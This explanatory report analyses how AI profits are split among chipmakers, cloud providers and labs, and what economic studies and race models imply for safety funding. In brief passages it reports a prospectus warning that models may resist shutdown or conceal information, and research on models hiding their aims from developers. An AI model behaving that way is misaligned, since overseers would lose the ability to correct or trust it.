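# How the distribution of AI profits affects safety funding and control over compute policy

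## Who earns money from AI, and what counts as spending on safety?

In the artificial intelligence industry, chipmakers sell processors to companies that run data centres, which rent computing capacity to the developers of AI models. The developers sell access to their models to businesses and the public. Profits vary widely among these companies. In the autumn of 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, kept about 67 cents of every dollar of sales as operating profit. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in.

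This gap also matters to people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A developer that is short of money may rush a model to market or skimp on testing. Research into harms that may be years away needs funding, and the profitable firms are the obvious source. Money also buys governance leverage, the ability to shape, block or enforce rules, or to impose conditions on another firm. A chipmaker has governance leverage if its lobbying can change export controls, which are government limits on selling listed technology, such as advanced chips, to certain countries or buyers. A cloud company has it if it can refuse to serve a customer until the customer proves who it is.

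Profits can affect safety through pressure on developers, money for research, and power over rules, and these effects can conflict. For example, the same chip profits could fund both safety research and a campaign against the rules that the researchers recommend.

### From chips to models

The makers of silicon and equipment are at the base of the chain. Nvidia designs chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and firms such as SK Hynix and Micron supply the memory. Cloud providers come next. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this group and are known as hyperscalers because they are very large. Smaller companies such as CoreWeave, called GPU clouds, mainly rent out AI chips. Compute means the chips and data centre capacity that developers use to train and run models. The firms that supply it, chiefly chipmakers and cloud providers, are the upstream firms.

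Frontier labs develop the most capable general AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, are independent labs funded by their own revenue and outside investors. Google DeepMind is a parent-owned lab, which its parent company can fund with money from its search and advertising businesses.

The layers overlap considerably. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud and builds the Gemini models, and it also supplies compute to its competitor Anthropic. Amazon sells access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through its cloud. Still, most of the money flows from model developers to compute suppliers. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about 58 cents for every dollar of revenue.

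### Four meanings of "profit"

Claims about who makes money from AI often go wrong because people mix up different measures. For example, Anthropic had either a small profit or a very large loss in the quarter ending September 30, 2026, depending on the measure.

Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and gains or losses on investments. Anthropic had revenue of just under $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. In its updated share prospectus, Anthropic attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of compute bought at short notice, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

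Companies also publish "adjusted" operating figures that leave out costs they consider unrepresentative. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that, without stock-based pay and the donation charges, Anthropic made a profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter. Leaving out stock pay is common, but it makes any company that pays its staff largely in shares look more profitable, even though existing shareholders bear the cost.

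Net profit is what remains of revenue after everything is counted, including interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion. About $21.9 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments because investors valued the company more highly. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can swap for shares, so the lender's claim grows when the company becomes more valuable. The company has to record that increase as a loss, even though no cash leaves its account.

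The same effect works in reverse for a company that owns a stake in a lab. Amazon (2026) reported that its quarterly operating income rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion in a year while its net income fell slightly, mainly because the earlier quarter included a $9.5 billion gain on its investments in Anthropic. NVIDIA's net income in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 was $58.3 billion, above its operating income of $53.5 billion, so its gains from outside the business must have exceeded its tax bill. Net profit is therefore a poor guide to what a layer of the industry earns from its customers.

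Free cash flow is cash from operations minus spending on buildings and equipment. It shows whether a company can pay for its own expansion. Operating profit does not, because a company that buys a $10 billion data centre spreads the cost over the years that it expects to use it, while the cash goes out at once. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of 2026, against a net loss of $104 billion for the same months. Both numbers are correct. (The $6.6 billion is cash from operations, before any spending on buildings and equipment, so it overstates free cash flow to the extent that Anthropic builds its own data centres.)

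The last term, rent, comes from economics, and no company reports it. Rent is profit above what a firm needs to keep supplying its product. It matters here because a firm could in principle lose its rent to a tax, a lower price or a gift to research and still produce as before. Anthropic's short-term compute bill probably includes some rent for its suppliers. Part of the extra price pays suppliers for the risk that their machines will stand idle once a short contract ends, and part reflects how badly buyers wanted scarce chips that summer. The published figures are not enough to separate the two.

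### The figures by layer

| Company and layer | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (chips), quarter to October 25, 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| Amazon Web Services (cloud), quarter to September 30, 2026 | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion | 39% |
| Anthropic (models), quarter to September 30, 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% |
| OpenAI (models), quarter to September 30, 2026 | about $10 billion | −$10.9 billion, adjusted | −109%, adjusted |

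Nvidia reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter, and its operating income was more than double that of a year earlier. A large part of this profit is probably economic rent, meaning profit beyond what it takes to keep the company developing and selling chips. Some of the profit rewards years of research that could have failed, and investors will not fund similar research without the hope of a large return. But Nvidia's operating expenses, which include its research, were $9.2 billion, while it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share purchases. It would probably keep selling chips even if it earned half as much.

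The cloud layer looks healthy or strained depending on the measure. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has a high margin, but Amazon as a whole had a free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September. Its operations generated $168.3 billion, and it spent roughly $211 billion on property and equipment, net of sales and incentives. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that chief executive Andy Jassy still plans $220 billion of capital spending for the year, largely on AI data centres, and that he says customers take up the new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installs it. If he is right, the spending will pay for itself, but if demand falters, Amazon will be left with a large stock of ageing chips.

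OpenAI's figures are less reliable because the company is private and does not publish accounts. The Wall Street Journal reported them from documents that OpenAI gave to investors, and the Chinese financial site 金融界 relayed the details in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. Revenue grew faster, by almost half, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, describes the $10.9 billion simply as operating losses, but adding the $2.6 billion of stock pay it excludes brings the loss to about $13.5 billion. Because the −109% in the table is an adjusted figure, it is fairer to compare it with Anthropic's adjusted 15%, which makes the gap between the two labs wider than the one shown in the table.

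### Who pays for the upstream profits?

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, set out the best-known version of this contrast in August 2026. He sorted companies into four layers and averaged the operating margins in each. Silicon and equipment had the highest average, at 41%, while models and applications averaged −59%. In most industries, Slok points out, the company that deals with the final customer tends to have the higher margin, but in AI the margin rises with distance from the customer.

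He concludes in Apollo (2026) that the boom's profits "are currently being funded by investors rather than earned from customers." Investors put money into the labs, the labs spend it on compute, and the upstream firms book it as profit. The 41% therefore lasts only as long as someone will finance the −59%.

The averages are rough. Slok gave every company in a layer equal weight, and his model layer contains only OpenAI and Anthropic, each represented by an outside estimate (for OpenAI, one from the first quarter). Anthropic later reported an operating profit of about 8% of revenue for the second quarter. If Slok's estimate for Anthropic was close to that, his figure for OpenAI must have been about −126%, and the average of −59% is far from either lab's margin. With the adjusted margins for the third quarter, the equal-weight average is −47%. Weighting the two labs by revenue, which seems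 more sensible for a claim about where money flows, gives about −31%, still a large loss but roughly half the one in the headline.

The labs' own fundraising is also too small to explain most of Nvidia's sales. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion from customers in the third quarter. Adding all of OpenAI's adjusted loss, on the assumption that investors covered it, gives the two labs about $38 billion to spend on everything, including salaries. Nvidia's revenue in its nearest quarter was three times that. The timing does not match exactly, since cloud companies buy chips first and rent them out over several years, but this does not change the conclusion.

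Much of the rest comes from the hyperscalers, which pay for chips with the large profits from their older businesses and, increasingly, with borrowed money. *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn’t make sense* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Bank of America analysis that found the five largest hyperscalers issued $121 billion of debt in 2025, four times their annual average over the previous five years. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, warned in June 2026 that the hyperscalers' AI investment was outpacing their earnings and free cash flow.

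Slok seems right that today's demand for AI products does not cover the cost of the build-out, but he overstates how much of that cost investors in the labs cover. Online shoppers, advertisers, ordinary cloud customers and bond buyers are paying for it too. This makes chipmakers' profits somewhat safer than his account implies, because a bad funding round at one lab would not end them. Chipmakers would be hurt far more if two or three hyperscalers stopped building.

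### Do the labs still run at a loss?

By the end of 2026, the usual 2025 account of who profited from AI needed correcting on labs and cloud companies. In that account, labs lost money while chipmakers and cloud companies got rich.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, and would have made one in the third quarter too without the donation charges. Mowshowitz (2026), reading the first version of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 956 million new shares at $83 each in its stock market listing, for a total of about $79 billion before costs. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, puts the company's value at that price at $1.5 trillion. A lab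 with this much money does not have to rush out a model to cover its short-term expenses.

Even the hyperscalers have been using up cash. Amazon's free cash flow went from an inflow of $14.8 billion to an outflow of $42.4 billion in one year, and Alphabet, Google's parent, said it also used more cash in the third quarter. Oracle, a smaller cloud provider that has staked much of its future on a $300 billion contract with OpenAI, had a negative cash flow of $23.7 billion in its 2026 fiscal year and carries nearly $130 billion of debt. These companies, except perhaps Oracle, could stop the outflow by building less. But a firm that is borrowing to build has less money for other purposes than its operating profit suggests.

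The premise holds in a narrower form. Chipmakers, Nvidia above all, have the large and dependable profits. Hyperscalers have large operating profits, most of which are already committed to new data centres. The independent labs now differ too much to be described together as losing money. OpenAI loses more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue, while Anthropic roughly breaks even. Both plan to spend far more than they earn. Even Anthropic's large reserves look smaller beside the roughly $895 billion it has committed to spend, mostly on compute. Both labs need either very fast growth or investors who continue to expect it, and that dependence is a more plausible source of pressure than last quarter's loss.

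### Three kinds of spending on safety

"Spending on safety" is an even vaguer term than "profit". It covers activities with quite different financial incentives, and a lab under pressure might well spend more on one while cutting another.

Product safety work includes anything customers notice and pay for, such as making a model more reliable or preventing its abuse. A bank that lets an AI agent into its systems wants some assurance that the agent will not delete its records, and it will choose its supplier accordingly. Upstream firms offer this kind of safety too. The products Amazon listed with its third-quarter results include Strands Box, free software that confines AI agents to rules set by the developer. Competition for customers should encourage such work, at least where customers can tell good work from bad.

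Even here, safety and revenue can conflict. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, more than the company's $1.3 billion operating loss over the same period. Not all of those violations were dangerous, and cutting off the customers would also have saved some compute. But the sum is large enough that strict enforcement would noticeably affect the company's finances.

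Long-horizon safety research deals with rare or future catastrophic harms and brings in little revenue now. Suppose a team wants to find out whether a model could learn to hide its aims from its developers. Success might matter a great deal to the world, but few customers would pay extra for it this year, and rival labs would get much of the benefit once the team published its results. FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, is a small example. It lets someone verify that an answer came from a particular model without seeing the model's inner workings, which could one day help outsiders check what a lab is running. Anthropic gave the code away and has no plans to deploy it.

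The line between long-horizon safety research and product safety work shifts over time. Anthropic's prospectus now warns investors that its models may resist shutdown or conceal information. Until recently, these were research topics with no commercial side, but as companies hand more work to AI agents, some may start paying for protection against such behavior. If so, customers will fund part of the long-horizon agenda. They are least likely to fund work on disasters so large that no customer could sue for damages afterwards.

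The cost of restraint is the sales a lab gives up when it delays a model, withholds it or limits who may use it. This can easily be the largest of the three, but the accounts don't record lost sales as an expense. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards and is sold only to customers in trusted programmes for cybersecurity and life-sciences work. Whatever other customers would have paid for Mythos is a cost of restraint.

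Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $5.7 billion a month. If a new model would raise sales by 10% (a figure invented for illustration), holding it back for a month would cost roughly $570 million, as much as the company's operating loss for the entire quarter. The true cost could be higher, because many customers use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work to whichever has the better model. It could also be lower, if they shift back just as quickly once the delayed model comes out.

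Whether a lab may choose to bear this cost is partly a legal matter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors therefore have more freedom than most to turn down revenue. Mowshowitz doubts that they will use much of it. He reads the prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety, and infers that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow the development of its most capable models only if the rest of the industry does the same.

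## Do firms under financial pressure cut safety?

Nobody knows yet how much revenue Anthropic will give up for safety, but economists have decades of data on how airlines, factories, mines and nuclear plants behave when money is tight. In most of the studies, firms under financial pressure have more accidents, though there are exceptions. The effects are moderate, mostly around 5–15%, and depend on the kind of pressure. A company that can't afford maintenance is in a different position from one that can but wants to hit a profit target.

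### How pressure could reduce safety

The simplest mechanism is a lack of cash. Safety spending costs money now and pays off slowly, through accidents that don't happen, so it is easy to leave out of a tight budget. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, argue that a firm short of cash may skip a precaution even when it would save money in the long run. They mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. US investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. (BP was a very profitable company at the time, so this looks more like budget pressure than a real shortage of money.)

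A firm may also give little weight to harm that is years away. Suppose a company expects an accident in ten years to cost it $100 million. At a discount rate of 5% a year, avoiding that cost is worth about $61 million today. If the company's investors demand a return of 30% a year, avoiding the same cost is worth about $7 million. A start-up could therefore reject a precaution that an established utility would buy, even if both expected the same accident.

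Limited liability causes problems even when a firm has plenty of cash and patience. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses firms that could cause more harm than they could pay for. Such a firm is "judgment proof" because a court can't collect more than the firm has.

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a product with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. If a safety measure would remove the risk entirely for $300 million, society would gain a net $700 million, while the firm would lose $200 million. A firm that cares only about its own money will not buy the measure. It may also launch products that it should not. If this product brings in $400 million of profit, the firm's expected gain is $300 million, while the public's expected loss is far larger.

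In Shavell's model, the efficient level of care *x* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident and *L* is the harm. A risk-neutral firm with assets *y* smaller than *L* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. If *L* is ten times *y*, as here, the firm stops spending on care when another dollar would still prevent ten dollars of expected harm.

The liability rule makes some difference to whether a firm buys a safety measure. Under strict liability a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than due care. Suppose a firm expects to lose $100 million to liability, and a measure that costs $80 million would halve the risk. Under strict liability the measure saves the firm $50 million in expected losses, so the firm declines it. Under negligence, if courts treat the measure as due care, buying it removes the whole expected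 loss, so the firm buys it. This stronger incentive depends on courts knowing what due care is.

Few such firms will buy insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for full cover in this example would be $1 billion, and $900 million of that would pay for harm the firm could otherwise leave to its victims. Governments can require insurance, and Texas did so for oil and gas drillers in 2001. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that environmental outcomes improved substantially among small firms, which had the most to gain from bankruptcy protection. Large drillers' violations of water protection rules barely changed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Some of the improvement came from small drillers cutting production, and those with the worst records left the business. This is good evidence that the judgment-proof problem exists in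 practice. The Texas requirement worked partly because insurers could base premiums on a driller's past record. Shavell shows that insurance can make firms more careless when insurers can't observe how much care the firms take.

A firm close to failure has a further reason to take risks. Suppose a company has $8 billion of assets and must repay $10 billion next year. If it does nothing, its creditors take everything. If it rushes out a product, it has a 20% chance of ending up with $20 billion and an 80% chance of ending up with $2 billion. Rushing lowers the company's expected assets to $5.6 billion, but the shareholders still prefer it because it gives them a 20% chance of keeping $10 billion.

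### When money runs short

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin in the previous year, because an accident can reduce profit in the year it happens. She used a Poisson regression, which suits counts of rare events, and controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes over time that affected every airline. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or about 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

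That basic estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size. But the effect became larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because good managers produce both profits and safety.

The effect was strongest at smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest. Data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 show a similar split. At small airlines, one extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents, while large airlines reported more incidents when they earned more. Incident reports are less reliable than accident records because a careful airline may report more of its problems. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that federal inspectors may leave them less room to cut safety.

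Cohn and Wardlaw studied 43,721 yearly injury records from workplaces belonging to 2,251 US firms between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation (about 22% of its assets), injuries were 5.6% higher the following year. Firms with more cash also had fewer injuries, but this relation disappeared when the researchers compared each workplace with itself over time.

They therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash firms had for reasons unrelated to safety. A 2004 tax holiday let companies bring foreign profits home at a lower tax rate. The credit freeze of 2007–08 hurt firms whose debts happened to come due then. Swings in the oil price changed how much oil companies could spend on their other businesses. In each case, injuries fell when firms had more cash or rose when they had less. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow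 reduces injuries by 8.4–11.9%.

Each of the three tests has a weakness. Only 19 firms were exposed to the oil price in the relevant way, and the two groups of workplaces already had different injury trends before the credit freeze. When the researchers matched workplaces within the same industry, the tax-holiday result held in one of their two statistical models but lost significance in the other. They also cite a smaller 2003 study by Filer and Golbe that found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt. Still, another explanation would have to account for three unrelated events that hit mostly different firms. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) also finds that workplace safety worsens when creditors gain control after a firm breaks the terms of a loan.

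### When stronger profit motives did no harm

Nuclear power is probably the best counterexample. Around 2000, price-regulated utilities sold about half of US reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Because the new owners kept any money they saved, some policymakers feared they would cut spending on safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes at the sold reactors with changes at the rest and found that safety had improved at the sold ones. They had fewer malfunctions, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also generated more electricity.

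Her explanation is that a running reactor was extremely profitable, so when a safety problem shut one down, its owner lost sales as well as having to pay for repairs. The old utilities could pass their costs on to customers, so they had less reason to avoid shutdowns.

The improvement may not be real, though. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors of data and method in earlier work. The effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns became much smaller, and it was statistically insignificant without 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their points in *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their result only removes the evidence that the sales helped, and doesn't show that the sales did harm, which was the original fear. A separate review of deregulated US airlines and railways and of the UK nuclear industry also found no widespread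 safety lapses, according to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*.

Hausman (2014) acknowledges limits to her result. Her data cover minor events, so she has to assume that these rise and fall with the risk of a catastrophe. The mechanism also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, since otherwise a safety problem might not reduce the owner's sales. And an owner who expects to shut a plant soon may skip repairs because there are few future profits to protect.

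Private equity buyouts also fit poorly with the cash-shortage theory. Buyout firms usually load the companies they acquire with debt, so Cohn and Wardlaw's earlier findings imply that injuries should rise. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) instead found a large and lasting fall in injuries after buyouts of listed companies. The University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall at 11–15%. An earlier draft, *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2018), gives a likely reason. It found no fall at companies that were already private, and it links the fall at listed companies to relief from stock market pressure for short-term results.

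### Profit targets and booms

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared firms that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Their article about the study, available as MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), gives a sample of 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 firms. Injury and illness rates were 5–15% higher at firms that met or just beat forecasts. In raw terms, about one worker in 24 was injured at those firms, against one in 27 elsewhere, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*.

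Firms that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries than firms that just made them, which suggests that a shortage of money doesn't fully explain the injuries. Caskey and Ozel's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), describes two ways to reach a target. A firm can cut discretionary spending such as training, or it can make people work faster or longer. Both were associated with more injuries at firms that just made their forecasts. The link between just making a forecast and injuries was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries raised a firm's workers' compensation costs, or where the firm relied on government contracts that it could lose over a poor safety record.

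One weakness of the design is that two firms can cut the same corners and land in different groups, because one just meets its forecast and the other still misses. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect which firms succeeded in raising profit enough, rather than which felt the most pressure.

According to Brigham Young University, Madsen's study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's goal, and became less likely as profits moved further above or below it. This appears to conflict with Rose's finding that lower profits are associated with more accidents. However, the two studies cover different periods and measure profit against different standards, so both could be right.

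Stock market scrutiny isn't always bad for safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds fewer injuries at firms that more analysts follow, and suggests that analysts act as outside monitors. But *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) finds that safety at US coal mines got worse under listed owners, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most.

Evidence from metal mining separates the two pressures most cleanly. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used changes in world metal prices, which an individual mine can't control. A high price gives the mine more cash for safety, but it also increases the revenue the mine loses when it spends an hour on safety instead of digging. Injuries and safety violations rose substantially when prices rose. But when a mine received extra cash without any change in the value of its own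 output, injuries fell. So a lack of money does harm safety, but in these mines the incentive to produce during a boom harmed it more.

### What carries over to AI labs?

These industries can count their accidents. Around 4% of workers in Cohn and Wardlaw's sample were injured each year, enough to notice a 10% change. There is no comparable count of the harms that long-horizon safety research deals with, and a frontier lab could halve its spending on that research without any visible change for years. Factories also know many of the remedies, such as replacing a steel hoisting cable with a safer synthetic one, while nobody has an equivalent list for preventing an AI system from hiding its aims. These differences make the research easier to cut and make it harder to say how much a given cut would reduce safety.

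Hausman's mechanism should apply reasonably well to product safety. If a failure takes a model offline or drives away a customer such as a bank, the lab loses revenue immediately. The mechanism applies less well to rare disasters. Also, no inspector in the United States can routinely shut down a frontier lab's model the way a nuclear regulator can shut down a reactor.

The airline and factory results on money are harder to apply to AI labs, because an airline that loses money is usually running out of it, while labs plan their losses and raise the money in advance. OpenAI's adjusted margin of −109% is so far outside the range of Rose's airlines that her basic estimate is of very little use here. Taken literally, it would imply almost three times the accident rate of a firm that breaks even. Anthropic has well over $100 billion on hand, so it is not short of cash in Cohn and Wardlaw's sense.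 Their findings would become relevant if investors stopped funding a lab that still needed their money.

Limited liability remains a problem even for rich labs. Anthropic's listing price of $1.5 trillion is fifteen times the cost of a $100 billion accident, but most of that value is expected future profits, and the accident might destroy many of them before a court could collect. No company in the industry, including Nvidia, could pay the damages from a catastrophe that costs tens of trillions of dollars, so moving profits from chipmakers to labs would do little to solve the problem.

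The labs seem to face pressure to meet targets more than a shortage of cash. They are selling during a boom, like the mines in the study by Charles and colleagues, and staff or chips assigned to safety tests could instead serve customers or train the next model. Anthropic's new public shareholders will also compare its growth with forecasts every quarter. More funding should help a lab that cuts safety because it has run out of money, but it may not help one that cuts safety to keep growing, because the investors who provide the money may also press for growth.

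## What do economic models say about profit, competition and AI safety?

Whether more money would make a lab safer depends partly on what the lab competes for, but there is not yet data on AI companies to measure this effect. Economists instead use models to work out how firms would respond to changes in the number of rivals, the price of compute or the size of the prize. The models give different results for different kinds of competition. In these models, businesses that use AI spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit when they compete for customers, while labs racing for a large prize neglect safety or move faster than safety research can follow.

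### When customers pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a customer service chatbot. The chatbot cuts an agency's costs but sometimes causes trouble, for example by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency then loses reputation or pays a fine, while the provider loses nothing directly.

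The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then bargains with each agency over an access fee. Each agency may then add safety training on its own data before competing for travellers.

Bargaining lets the provider charge more for a safer model. Suppose the chatbot saves an agency $100,000 a year and its accidents cost $40,000, so it is worth $60,000 to the agency. If the two sides bargain equally well, the provider gets $30,000 on top of its running costs. Safety training that halves the accidents makes the chatbot worth $80,000 and raises the provider's share to $40,000. The provider will therefore pay up to $10,000 per customer for that training, although the training adds $20,000 of value.

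An agency tops up whatever safety training the provider has done. Its own investment is

k = max(0, K − n^ρ), where K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Here *k* is the number of safety examples the agency collects, and *K* is the total level of safety it wants. *n* is the number of examples from the provider (plus one, for the safety the model starts with), and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's examples carry over to the agency's work. *b* is the accident cost that training can remove, and *β* is how quickly that cost falls as examples accumulate. *A* is how much profit the agency loses when its cost per sale rises, and *λ* is the price of one example.

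As long as agencies still add examples of their own, a provider that charges a flat subscription collects n = (mφρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ)) examples, where *m* is the number of agencies, *φ* is the provider's share of the gains from bargaining, and *λₚ* is what it pays per example. The same formula without *φ* gives the number that maximizes both the industry's profit and market welfare (profit plus the benefit to consumers). With *φ* and *ρ* both at one half, the provider collects a quarter of that number. The finished chatbots are no less safe, because the agencies make up the shortfall, though at greater expense. The provider's underinvestment lowers final safety only where the agencies have stopped adding examples.

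Competition enters through *A*. An agency with lower costs sells more, partly by taking business from its rivals. It counts all of that as a gain, while the industry as a whole gains much less. With four agencies whose services are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), *A* is three times as large as it would be if they maximised joint profit. If *β* is 1, each agency then wants 73% more safety than is best for the industry's profit, and 5% more than is best for market welfare. (That measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.)

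Adding competitors doesn't always make products safer. In the same example, going from two agencies to four lowers the safety each one wants by about 15%, because each sells less and has less profit to protect. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes nothing, since the provider recovers the cost through its fees. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks.

### When labs race each other

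The best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016), does not include customers. In it, *n* teams each try to build the first powerful AI. Each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works without a disaster. The team with the highest capability minus *s* wins.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *se*, where *e* measures how much the team minds a rival's success. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case the cut only adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The team stops cutting when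 *se*/*μ* equals 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, going from two teams to five lowers the safety level from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%.

In this case, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival skimps on safety to stay ahead.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gets a more hopeful result by letting two firms watch and respond to each other. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Both firms race when this risk is low, but when it is high they slow to the pace of safety knowledge without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels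 of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

As a rough calculation, suppose racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed of development, and the risk from developing ahead of that knowledge is constant. Both firms then do better by pacing development to safety knowledge once the risk exceeds 5% a year, but they may still race if each expects the other to.

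In this model, the danger comes from secrecy, because a firm that hides its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. I don't think this contradicts Armstrong and colleagues.

The teams in their model choose once and can't react to each other, so knowing more only makes them more tempted to race. Firms that can react need to see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh also find that patient firms pace more readily, so investors who demand quick returns make restraint harder.

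Giving every AI lab more money could raise or lower the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), depending on how many labs are racing to build it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk once AGI arrives reverses at a critical number of firms. Above that number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

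### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, splits the incentive to race into parts. Three labs pass through a dangerous period that starts when AI can automate AI engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time. A lab will accept another month of delay only if the month lowers its cumulative hazard (the monthly risks of catastrophe added up) by at least

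Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

*N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate. *κ* is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The term *Nr* is the sum of *r*, which reflects ordinary impatience, and (*N* − 1)*r*, which arises because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates for everyone.

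| Part of the hurdle, per month of delay | At Gan's discount rate, 3% a year | At 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Danger that falls on other labs | 0.50% | 5.0% |
| Contest for the prize | 7.5% | 0.75% |
| Total | 8.25% | 8.25% |

The contest is the largest part of the hurdle at the lower discount rate, but nobody has measured it. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, calculates the hurdle that would lead them to do so, and attributes to the contest whatever impatience and shared danger can't explain. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with a higher discount rate, the return that investors in a risky start-up might demand. Impatience and shared danger then explain almost all of the hurdle. For a lab that depends on such investors, the cost of capital could matter as much as the prize for winning.

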